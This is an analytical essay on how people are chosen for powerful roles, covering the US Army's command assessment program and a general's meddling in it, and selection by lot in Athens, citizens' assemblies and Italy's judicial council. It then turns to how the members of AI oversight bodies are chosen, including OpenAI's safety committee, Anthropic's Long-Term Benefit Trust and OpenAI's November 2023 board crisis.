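Military promotion boards usually judge officers by their written records. For decades, US Army boards chose battalion commanders, who each lead several hundred soldiers, by reading evaluations from the candidates' superiors. Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* reports that a board had over 1,000 files to review and spent only minutes on some. One former officer calculated that the decisive comments averaged 18 words per evaluation.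 Boards generally read five evaluations, so the decisive comments on an officer totaled about 90 words.

In 2019 the U.S. Army began testing candidates for battalion command in person, in what became the Command Assessment Program. The Army's *Battalion Commander Assessment Program* (2019) lists cognitive, non-cognitive, physical, verbal and written assessments. Peers and subordinates also rated the candidates anonymously, and a psychologist evaluated them.

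Finally, five generals interviewed each candidate. *Army Secretary Fires 4-Star General Who Meddled in Promotion of Unfit Subordinate* (2024) reports that, to prevent favoritism, the candidate sat behind a curtain and the generals received few details about the candidate. The Army chose the generals at random only hours beforehand so that nobody could lobby them. The generals then voted on whether the candidate was ready for command.

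Candidates who failed could try again, and a psychologist gave them feedback. The U.S. Army's *CAP25 closes with largest assessment of candidates to date* reports that the Army had removed a three-year limit on repeat attempts. Offering feedback and another attempt was fairer than the Italian scheme, which will give rejected candidates no reasons. It also gave people a chance to change the behavior that had troubled their colleagues, though some might only learn to hide it.

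There is little evidence on whether the program produced better commanders. James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, and J.P. McGee, who directed the task force behind the program, pointed to an officer who ranked last out of 30 under the old system and first under the new one. At least one of the systems misjudged this officer, but the example does not show which. To find out which system chooses better commanders, the Army would have to track the officers each one preferred and compare, for example, how often they were removed from command and how their soldiers rated them.

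Hiring research gives the program some indirect support, since structured interviews, work samples and ratings by colleagues all predict performance better than most alternatives. The program's anonymous reviews also provided information that superiors often lack. A bully may be charming to the person who writes the evaluation, and the former officer told Task & Purpose that the reviews often exposed such people.

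The program may also have put off some good candidates. In 2024 about 54% of eligible senior officers declined to take part, up from 40% in 2019, according to Fox News. The assessment is not the only possible reason, as *More than Half of Senior Army Officers Are Turning Down Command Consideration* (2024) reports that many preferred the stability of a staff job or chose to retire. A smaller pool makes any screen less useful, whatever the cause.

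### A general and his favored officer

In October 2023 all five generals on a panel voted against a lieutenant colonel who worked for General Charles Hamilton, the four-star head of Army Materiel Command. Army Times' *General suspended for alleged meddling in ex-assistant’s command board* (2024) cites a memo in which the program's director, Colonel Robert O'Brien, gave the panel's unanimous reason as "counterproductive leadership". She ranked in the bottom 1% of 811 candidates.

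The Army's inspector general later investigated what Hamilton did before and after the vote. Task & Purpose's *Army fires 4-star general for improper influence in subordinate’s selection for command* and the Military.com report on his dismissal describe the findings:

1. Before the interview, Hamilton asked to see the officer's peer and subordinate reviews and to watch her panel. He showed no interest in watching anyone else's.
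2. After she failed, he complained that the psychologist's briefing had been too negative. She got a second panel within two days, although candidates who failed normally had to wait a year.
3. He contacted four generals who were serving on panels. Some of them recalled him saying that they might see someone he knew.
4. She failed again. Hamilton then told the chief of staff, General Randy George, that the process had treated her unfairly, without mentioning his calls to the panel members.
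5. George directed his staff to put her on the list of officers eligible for command, where she ranked 100th out of 811.

Army Secretary Christine Wormuth removed the officer from the list in March 2024, after Military.com reported the story, and fired Hamilton that December. The investigators concluded that Hamilton and the officer had a prohibited relationship but found no conclusive evidence that it was sexual. Neither Task & Purpose nor Military.com found evidence of wrongdoing by the officer.

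Hamilton denied pressuring anyone. He said he had been trying to expose bias against Black officers, including this one, and had heard that some of her peers planned to use their reviews to ruin her chances. He also said that a member of the program's staff had suggested the second panel, and that at least eleven other officers had received one in the same cycle. The investigators did not accept his explanation, noting that panels were normally repeated for administrative or technical reasons and that no other general had asked for one since the program began.

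Hamilton's conduct does not show whether his complaint about the reviews was justified. The curtain hid candidates from the generals, but the candidates' colleagues knew whom they were rating, and the psychologist passed on their opinions before the interview. The former officer who defended the program argued that it is easy to tell one person with a grudge from several people who describe the same extreme behavior. That is true if the reviewers form their views independently, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they have talked to one another or share a prejudice. The Army could have checked for prejudice by publishing pass rates by race and sex and testing whether reviews predicted later performance equally well for each group.

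Only the panels withstood the attempt to interfere with the program, although the Army said that the program as a whole had. Two sets of generals rejected the officer, and some of those Hamilton called reported him. But the chief of staff had final authority over the list, and nobody outside the Army reviewed his decision. According to the investigators, his staff concentrated on finding a way to "get to yes". The blind interviews made little difference once someone could appeal privately to the chief of staff, and the officer might have taken command if journalists had not found out.

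### Return to the paper boards

Wormuth made the program permanent on 16 January 2025, days before leaving office. Her directive called it "a critical component" of the selection process, but some generals thought the program was open to favoritism (*In Her Final Days in Office*, 2025). Her successor, Dan Driscoll, paused it in August 2025, and by early September the Army had cancelled it and gone back to boards that read superiors' evaluations (*Army cancels Biden era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias*, Army Times, 2025). An Army spokesperson linked the cancellation to a Pentagon review of promotion procedures and said the boards would ignore earlier assessment results.

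The boards now rely on superiors' evaluations. That is an odd remedy if favoritism was the worry, because Hamilton had given the lieutenant colonel the highest possible marks in her yearly evaluations.

On 22 September 2026 Hegseth announced another test, the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for a first star. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*, reports that the evaluation measures how candidates make decisions under pressure when given a military problem. This kind of work sample is a sensible choice because it comes closer to testing judgment than a clearance or a polygraph does. Its value will depend on who scores the answers and whether the defense secretary can overrule the result.

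The end of the Army's program also makes a better study possible. For several years, battalions will have had commanders selected under each system, and the Army has kept records on both groups. The comparison would be imperfect because the pool of volunteers and the demands on commanders will have changed, but it could provide more evidence about the value of blind panels and colleagues' reviews than the program's supporters or critics have so far.

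## Choosing members by lot

The Army drew the generals for its interview panels at random so that nobody could lobby them. Sortition applies the same idea to the members of a public body. Its organizers stop trying to pick the best people so that nobody can pick friends or allies. Members drawn at random from all candidates would average about 0.35 standard deviations lower in judgment than the top tenth on a screen with an *r* of 0.2, by the arithmetic used earlier for hiring. That loss is reasonable if an interested party controls the screen, but harder to justify if the screen is run honestly.

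### Lot and scrutiny in Athens

Classical Athens filled its courts, its Council of 500 and most of its magistracies by lot. Citizens put their name tokens into rows of slots in a stone slab, and an official released colored dice from a tube beside it. The color of each die determined whether a whole row was accepted or rejected.

In Athens, a man chosen by lot went through a public scrutiny, the dokimasia, before taking office. The examiners checked that he descended from citizens on both sides and asked whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had done his military service. For offices that handled large sums, they also looked at his property. Any citizen could then accuse him. Nobody tested whether he could do the job, which the Athenians took for granted, or asked how he weighed evidence.

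This scrutiny screened men out for past conduct, and it came after the draw. A hostile examiner could block a man he disliked, but the replacement was also chosen by lot. Athenians still used the scrutiny against political enemies. Some years after the fall of the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled the city in 404 and 403 BC, a man named Mantitheus had to answer the charge that he had served in their cavalry. The charge was about his political allegiance, much as complaints about an American judge's temperament are often about politics.

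### How organizers draw an assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people who hear experts, discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Recent ones have dealt with abortion in Ireland and climate change in France. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Organizers invite a large random sample of residents. Most don't want to take part, and those who do form the pool.
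2. Everyone in the pool reports characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, and sometimes an opinion on the topic.
3. A computer program draws a panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas. A panel of 100 might need exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree.

In one of the 86 real lotteries they studied, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats.

The quotas exist because volunteers differ from the public. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, based on a real panel about climate policy, in which people who worried less about climate change made up 20% of the population but only 4% of the volunteers. People with less education also tend to volunteer less.

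The researchers measured this skew in eight real pools. For each group, they divided its share of the population by its share of the volunteers, then subtracted the lowest ratio in the pool from the highest. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 15.3. So even in the most balanced pool, some group's share of the volunteers was less than a third of its share of the population, and in the most skewed pool it was less than a fifteenth.

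Quotas correct this only for the characteristics that organizers count, which don't include patience or curiosity. Someone who gives up several weekends to discuss public policy with strangers is probably more sociable and more interested in politics than a neighbor who throws the letter away. Quotas don't remove that difference, because they adjust the size of each group without changing who volunteers within it. For example, the few people who care little about the climate but volunteer anyway may differ from others who care little about it. Some members also drop out at the last minute, which makes the panel less representative (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026, *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortiton*). Choosing by lot therefore prevents selectors from favoring certain temperaments, but the panel is still skewed by who volunteers.

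### Lying to get a seat

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. In the climate example, 100 people volunteer for ten seats, and the quota reserves two seats for people who are less concerned. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of being chosen. By claiming to be less concerned, the same volunteer competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance. If four concerned volunteers do this, one of the two reserved seats will on average go to one of them, though the panel will still appear to meet its quota.

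Organizers can check a volunteer's age but not their opinions. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) report in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that practitioners have noticed that people who misreport usually claim to belong to a marginalized group, especially when the claim is hard to verify, and seem to act alone. That could change if assemblies gain real power.

Flanigan and colleagues point out that no selection method can remove the incentive to lie, because a representative panel requires giving better odds to members of groups that volunteer less. But some methods reward lying far more than others. The widely used Leximin method makes the lowest selection chance among volunteers as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The researchers proved that under Leximin, a single liar can sometimes raise their chance of selection to 100%.

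Suppose the panel must be half urban and half rural, and half graduates and half non-graduates. Nearly all the volunteers are urban graduates, a few are urban non-graduates or rural graduates, and none are rural non-graduates. No urban graduate can get a seat, because each one would need a rural non-graduate to balance them. If one urban graduate pretends to be a rural non-graduate, the other urban graduates have a chance, but only on panels that include the liar, so leximin puts the liar on every panel.

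The simplest remedy is to recruit more volunteers. With twice as many in the climate example, the liar would be one of nine people competing for two seats, and lying would raise their chance of being selected from 4% to 22%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 32. Organizers could also drop the quotas on the traits where volunteers differ most from the population, but those quotas do the most to make the panel representative.

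Other remedies change the method of drawing. Holding down the highest chance of selection means volunteers gain less by lying, but in all eight pools, the versions that Flanigan and colleagues tested left at least one volunteer with no chance. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes the sum of two ratios: the highest chance divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. In seven of nine real panels, it came within 10% of the best possible result on both the highest and the lowest chance.

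The method that de Azevedo and Gölz propose is easier to explain. It gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, as if someone drew names at random, checked the quotas, and started again until a draw passed. Under certain assumptions, volunteers can gain about as little from lying as under any method. Because so many panels are possible, nobody can predict who will be chosen and bribe them beforehand. The method worked on 78 of the 86 real lotteries and ran out of time on the rest. However, it gives some volunteers a very low chance of selection.

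The lottery also has to be protected from manipulation by the people running it. Organizers can publish an anonymized list of 1,000 possible panels and draw one in public. Volunteers can then work out their chances by counting the panels they are on. Outsiders can't check a temperament screen this way, because they can't recompute an interviewer's impression.

### Representative or right

According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), the two main advantages claimed for sortition are representation and fairness. Accuracy is separate from both, and the usual test of an assembly doesn't measure it.

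A referendum can test how closely an assembly's views match the public's. In 2017, 64% of the members voting in Ireland's assembly supported access to abortion without restriction as to reason, and the next year 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban. The questions differed, but the assembly was clearly close to the public. British Columbia's assembly was further away. In 2004 its 160 members, nearly all chosen by lot, studied electoral systems for most of a year and then voted 146 to 7 for a new one. In the referendum 58% of voters agreed, just short of the 60% that the government required. The vote totals can't show whether the members had learned something that most voters had not or a year together had made them think alike.

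Deliberation changes opinions. In September 2019 the political scientists James Fishkin and Larry Diamond brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend of moderated discussion on five issues. Compared with a control group, the participants moved closer to one another on the policies that had divided them most, and Democrats and Republicans came to dislike each other less. This is good evidence that people from opposing parties can discuss politics civilly under the right conditions, but not that their new opinions were better. The organizers of such events also choose the briefing papers and speakers, so someone who controls those could steer a panel chosen fairly by lot.

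Researchers can check accuracy when a question has a correct answer. They can test what members know before and after the discussion, ask them to forecast something that will soon happen, or give them a past case whose outcome they haven't heard. The question before a jury has a correct answer too, though in the Chicago experiment nobody knew whether the randomly drawn juries had found it. But no later event can settle a value judgment, such as whether abortion should be legal. For such questions, the best available check is whether the members resemble the public they decide for, and choosing members by lot has a clear advantage over screening on that measure.

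### Can a random group beat the experts?

Some supporters of sortition claim that it improves accuracy as well. They often rely on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, usually summarized as "diversity trumps ability". The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses it to argue for giving more power to ordinary citizens.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the theorem's conditions. There are four possible proposals and three problem solvers, each of whom either improves a proposal or leaves it alone:

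| Proposal | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | changes it to B | leaves it | changes it to B |
| B | 0.50 | leaves it | changes it to C | leaves it |
| C | 0.75 | changes it to D | leaves it | leaves it |
| D | 1.00 | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it |

If all four proposals are equally likely starting points, Solver 1 does best alone, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. When people work in pairs, taking turns until neither can improve the proposal, two copies of Solver 1 still average 0.75 because they get stuck in the same places. Solvers 2 and 3, the two weaker individuals, average 0.81 together, and Solvers 1 and 2 always reach D.

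The theorem extends this to large groups. If the population contains unlimited copies of each solver, a group of the top performers contains only copies of the best one. A large random group almost certainly includes every kind of solver and therefore finds the best answer.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in 2014, and several authors defended it. Romaniega renews the attack and argues that the assumptions do nearly all the work:

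- Everyone agrees on which proposals are better.
- Nobody ever makes a proposal worse.
- For every imperfect proposal, someone in the population can improve it.
- The population contains identical copies of the best solver, so that a group of top performers has nothing to teach one another.

Under assumptions Romaniega considers more realistic, including no copies, the result reverses and ability beats diversity. Romaniega still treats diversity as one factor among several.

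The criticism is right about the theorem's use in politics. An assembly or oversight body violates the first assumption whenever its members disagree about what matters, and the second whenever a persuasive member talks the others out of a sound view. Still, a person's score doesn't show how much they would add to a group, so a screen that always picks the same type of person may fill a body with people who share a blind spot. The mock juries described earlier, in which racially mixed groups made fewer factual errors than all-white ones, are better evidence for this than the theorem.

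Even this modest point doesn't favor choosing by lot over careful selection. In the example, a random pair of different solvers would average 0.85, while a selector who knew the solvers' strengths would pick Solvers 1 and 2, who together score 1.00. Choosing by lot works better when selectors don't know who complements whom, or can't be trusted to use that knowledge.

### Leaders chosen partly by lot

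Selectors can also combine screening with a lottery by shortlisting good candidates and choosing among them by lot. In the 17th century, a few powerful families controlled appointments at the University of Basel. A 1718 law required candidates for a professorship to prove their qualifications. If more than three were eligible, the professors split by lot into three groups, each group named one candidate by secret vote, and a final lot chose among the three. Venice chose its head of state through alternating rounds of lots and votes.

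In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested a version of the Basel method. They thought that winning a competition might make overconfident people feel entitled to abuse their power, and that owing the position partly to luck would restrain them. They divided 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave everyone 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer became leader. In another third, the researchers chose the leader by lot from the top three scorers, and in the rest they chose by lot from all six members.

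The leader then divided money within the group. An equal split gave each of the six people 210 units, worth about $23. At the other extreme, the leader could take 370 units and leave the others with 10 each, which cut the group's total by two thirds. The researchers classed this option as selfish, along with a milder one that gave the leader 270 units and the others 130 each. They classed leaders as overconfident if they overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

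The table shows how many leaders chose selfishly. The last column follows from the study's regression, and the one before it by subtraction.

| How the group got its leader | Leader's extra correct answers | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | almost 7 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3.5 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
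| Lot among all six | 1.5 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

The partial lot seems to have restrained the overconfident leaders, as Berger and colleagues predicted. But the other leaders behaved worse under it, and overall the three methods produced almost the same number of selfish decisions. The researchers say that hubris concerns only overconfident people, and they leave the other leaders to future work. An appointing body has to consider both groups, because it could appoint someone from either.

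Another problem is that the students estimated their own scores after learning whether they had become leader. A student who had just heard that they had the top score might well raise their estimate, so the "overconfident" leaders in the three conditions may not be the same sort of people. The experiment is a reason to study partial lots further, but it doesn't show that they make leaders behave better.

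A partial lot could still help if ordinary selection favors overconfident people, which this experiment did not test. It may do so. In a field study in *Playing the trump card*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues found that personnel consultants tended to rate overconfident candidates for a leadership job as more suitable. Fortune (2024) describes research in which people who put themselves forward as managers did worse than people assigned to the role, because they overrated themselves, especially their social skills. A body that fills its seats from eager applicants may therefore start with an overconfident pool, and a lot among those applicants would not change that.

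The stronger case for a partial lot is that it protects against capture. Suppose that ten people apply for one seat and the screen's scores correlate with judgment at *r* = 0.2. Compared with a random pick, taking the highest scorer gains about 0.31 standard deviations of judgment on average, and drawing from the top three gains about 0.21. But with the draw, a sponsor who coaches a favorite to the top of the list gets that person appointed only one time in three. That protection is worth the loss in judgment when the screen is weak and the seat is powerful.

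### Italy's vote on a lottery

Italy came close to choosing members of the Consiglio superiore della magistratura by lot to protect this powerful council from capture. The council set the criteria for the psychological test, and organized factions of magistrates dominate its elections. In 2019 investigators recorded Luca Palamara, a former member, and politicians discussing who should become Rome's chief prosecutor.

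In October 2025 Parliament approved a constitutional amendment that would have separated the careers of judges and prosecutors. Crocamo (2026) reports in *Italy Rejects Judicial Reform in Constitutional Referendum* that it would also have split the council in two, one for each profession, with members chosen by lot, and created a new disciplinary court. Magistrates would have been drawn from the whole profession, and lay members from a list that Parliament compiled.

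Supporters said choosing members by lot would break the hold of the factions (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Their argument is strongest for the magistrates' seats. Everyone in that draw would already have passed a hard examination and exercised serious power, so, as in Basel, candidates would have been screened before the lot was drawn. The draw would also have included people who would never campaign for a seat.

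Opponents replied that a lottery ignores merit, and that smaller, weaker councils would be easier for politicians to influence. The first objection is partly right, since a good judge may be poor at choosing court presidents or running a disciplinary system. But faction leaders don't necessarily choose for those skills either. The second objection applies mainly to the lay seats. If 70% of the people on Parliament's list were allies of the government, they would get 70% of the lay seats on average, even in a fair draw.

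Chance can also produce a lopsided body. If a faction made up 40% of all judges and the lot filled 20 seats, that faction would have about a 13% chance of winning an outright majority. Quotas could prevent this, but then judges would have to declare their factions, and some would have a reason to lie.

On 22 and 23 March 2026, 53.25% of voters rejected the amendment, on a turnout of 58.9% (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026)). They had to accept or reject the whole package, and many probably based their vote on the separation of careers or on Giorgia Meloni's government, so the result is weak evidence of what Italians think of choosing council members by lot. Carucci (2026), in *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity?*, disputes the common view that voters simply stopped an illiberal reform.

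The magistrates have since elected a new council in the old way. Andrea Mirenda, the only independent member of the outgoing council, said every winner owed the seat to a nomination by one of the power groups (Pandolfini, 2026, *Andrea Mirenda*). Mirenda supports neither the factions nor the left-wing groups that did best, so this is a partisan reading. Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, says it will reintroduce the separation of careers (Frosina, 2026, *Separazione delle carriere, Forza Italia ci riprova*).

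## How members of AI oversight bodies are chosen

In most bodies that oversee frontier AI, sitting members or a government pick people whose careers they already know. None of the bodies uses a lottery or a psychological test. How much the selection method matters depends on the body's powers. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, while most other bodies can only advise or appoint the people who decide.

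### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI (2024) created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. One of its first members was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. That September, the board gave the committee authority of its own, and Altman left it.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the company promise to preserve its safety committee's authority to halt releases. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety decisions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the interests of stockholders. The committee therefore has wide discretion, and Maroney expects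 temperament to matter most under that condition.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose new directors themselves and appoint the board of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. Neither attorney general gained a say in who sits on the committee. The two states' agreements set no term of office or qualifications for its members, although the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists one restriction, that the chair must not sit on the company's board.

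The California memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, which excludes employees, managers and anyone with a "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides who meets this standard. The rule covers only conflicts of interest, so a rash or timid person would qualify if they had none.

Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training, so the company helps train the people who oversee it.

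OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight Foundation directors, and three more joined in 2026. Nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, is also on the committee, according to Inside Philanthropy. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, joined it in 2024.

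Christiano's appointment is the only one for which OpenAI has come close to citing temperament as a reason. The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and pointed to his record as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. That record is better evidence of temperament than a questionnaire, because he built it before there was a seat he could try to win.

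Christiano's record also shows which way he leans. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. These views probably make him readier than most to ask for a delay. Because he published them, everyone can see this in advance, which they could not if OpenAI had simply described him as cautious.

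### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose main power is to elect the company's directors. It also advises the company's leaders, but it doesn't approve releases. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who serve one-year terms and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee may have a financial stake in it (Anthropic).

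The bar on financial stakes is stricter than OpenAI's rules. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, so the nonprofit gains financially when the company does, even though the committee is supposed to ignore that gain.

Anthropic's board chose the trust's first trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviewing, and said it had looked for thoughtfulness and strong character as well as an understanding of AI. It has not published how it assessed these qualities. A year of meetings could reveal more than a single interview would, but informal interviews did poorly in the hiring research. The board also had an interest in the result, since the trustees would later choose some of its members.

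The current chair is Buddy Shah. Anthropic said it later appointed Richard Fontaine for his expertise in national security and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for his expertise in law and international affairs. When Chris Liddell joined the board of directors, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that the company looked for "judgement and experience" in directors (Anthropic), qualities that companies commonly cite when they announce new directors.

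In 2026 the appointment of Vas Narasimhan gave directors chosen by the trust four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board (Anthropic). They can outvote the other three directors, who include Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. The trust can influence a model's release only by choosing the right directors months or years earlier, so that choice matters more than anything it says about a particular model.

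A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority they need grows over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A 2024 critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cited this as a reason to doubt that the trust had any real authority. The trust has since appointed a majority of the board, so it is not powerless in practice, but it is still unknown how stockholders would respond if its directors blocked a very profitable model.

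### Expert panels in Europe and at the UN

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of up to sixty experts, whom the European Commission picks for renewable two-year terms. Members must have expertise, be independent of AI developers, and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". Diligence is close to conscientiousness, so the Act requires a disposition, but it doesn't specify how applicants should demonstrate it.

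The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk, but it can't block the model. After an alert, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing. So in Europe, how the Commission chooses the officials who read the alerts matters more than how the panel is chosen.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarizes evidence for governments and has no power over any company. The Secretary-General proposes forty people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members need expertise, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. A wide spread of countries makes sense for this job because governments are more likely to trust a summary that one of their own scientists helped write.

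| Body | Who chooses members | Term | Disposition | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit's directors | None set in the 2025 agreements | Mentioned for one member | Can halt it |
| Anthropic's trust | Sitting trustees, consulting the company | One year | Character, for the first trustees | Elects directors who can halt it |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Two years, renewable | Diligence and objectivity | Can send an alert |
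| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | Three years | None named | None |

None of the four has published a method for assessing disposition, or any evidence that its members have the dispositions it mentions.

### Proposed American regulators

Members of Congress have proposed three laws that would let the US government block dangerous models. None had passed by early December 2026, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department:

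- The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it in July. Under that version the government could suspend a model's development as well as its release, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.
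- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would make the regulator's temperament matter most, because the regulator would have to decide about every advanced model. An indecisive regulator holds models back under a law that requires approval, but lets them through under a law that only allows the government to step in.

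The Commerce secretary might choose the AI regulator. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have had the secretary appoint the director of the federal center that tests AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, so a director who blocked a model that the White House wanted released might soon lose the job.

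The government can already slow a release without any of these laws. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Officials who do this have more influence over a release than the EU's sixty experts, but they did not go through any selection process for the task.

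### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board is the best-known example of an AI oversight body using its power. In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The outsiders were D'Angelo, Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur).

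1. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Four votes is the smallest majority on a board of six, so any one of them could have prevented it.
2. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples.
3. Investors pressed for his return. Microsoft, the largest, had learned of the decision only just before the announcement. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.
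4. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
5. Altman returned after five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board acted within its authority when it fired Altman, and it did so because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. His conduct did not require his removal, according to the summary, and the old board acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting him respond. It also did not expect its decision to destabilize the company.

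### Did the directors lack judgment?

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote to dismiss Altman. That was long enough to prepare a fuller explanation for the staff. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive without giving an example of their concerns, so employees had little reason to side with them.

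The summary is not neutral, since the new board commissioned the review and then kept Altman. But the previous board's failure to anticipate the revolt is hard to dispute. It was a forecasting error and, unlike most errors of judgment, it became clear within days. The employees had an obvious reason to object, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a crisis put that sale at risk.

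The other reading is that the directors had too little information and too little power. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave some support to her account. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the testimony of Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and she said she did not believe this was true.

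Murati now runs a competing company, though she testified under oath. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy, but conceded that he had at times in his life not told the truth (OPB). The concession proves little, because most people could say the same.

The secrecy also makes more sense on this reading. Toner has said the directors feared Altman would work to undermine them if he found out beforehand. Someone who believes the chief executive misleads the board has a reason not to give him notice. That explains the speed of the decision, but not the lack of an explanation after they removed him, when there was nothing left to hide from him.

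The directors' legal power was of little use because they could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't stop the staff from leaving for Microsoft. Without the staff, the nonprofit would have had little left to govern. Wiser directors might have seen this and chosen a smaller step, such as hiring their own investigators first, but they would still have had to rely on the company for most of their information.

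Both readings therefore seem partly right. The directors handled the dismissal badly, and better handling might not have been enough. Whether Altman deserved to be dismissed is a separate question, and WilmerHale's report, the only full investigation of it, has not been published.

### What each reading implies for screening

If the directors lacked judgment, an oversight body should look for people who would have handled the dismissal better. A work sample is the most promising way to find them. Assessors could give candidates the file as it stood in early November 2023, with the names changed, and ask what they would do and how they would expect the staff to react. A forecasting test might also help.

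A temperament questionnaire would be less useful, because people disagree about which trait was at fault. Someone who thinks that the dismissal was a mistake might screen for patience and agreeableness. Someone who thinks that it was right but failed for lack of nerve would screen for courage, and would point to Sutskever's change of mind within three days. The two screens would favor almost opposite candidates. The choice between them depends on whether Altman should have gone, so a selector who picks one has already taken a side. (The same problem affects proposals to test powerful people for malevolent traits, since critics and admirers of a chief executive rarely agree on what counts as manipulation.)

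If the directors mainly lacked information and power, no screening would have helped much. Suppose a committee reviews ten dangerous models but sees the decisive test result for only five of them. Members with perfect judgment would stop five models, while members who see every result but overlook the danger three times in ten would stop seven.

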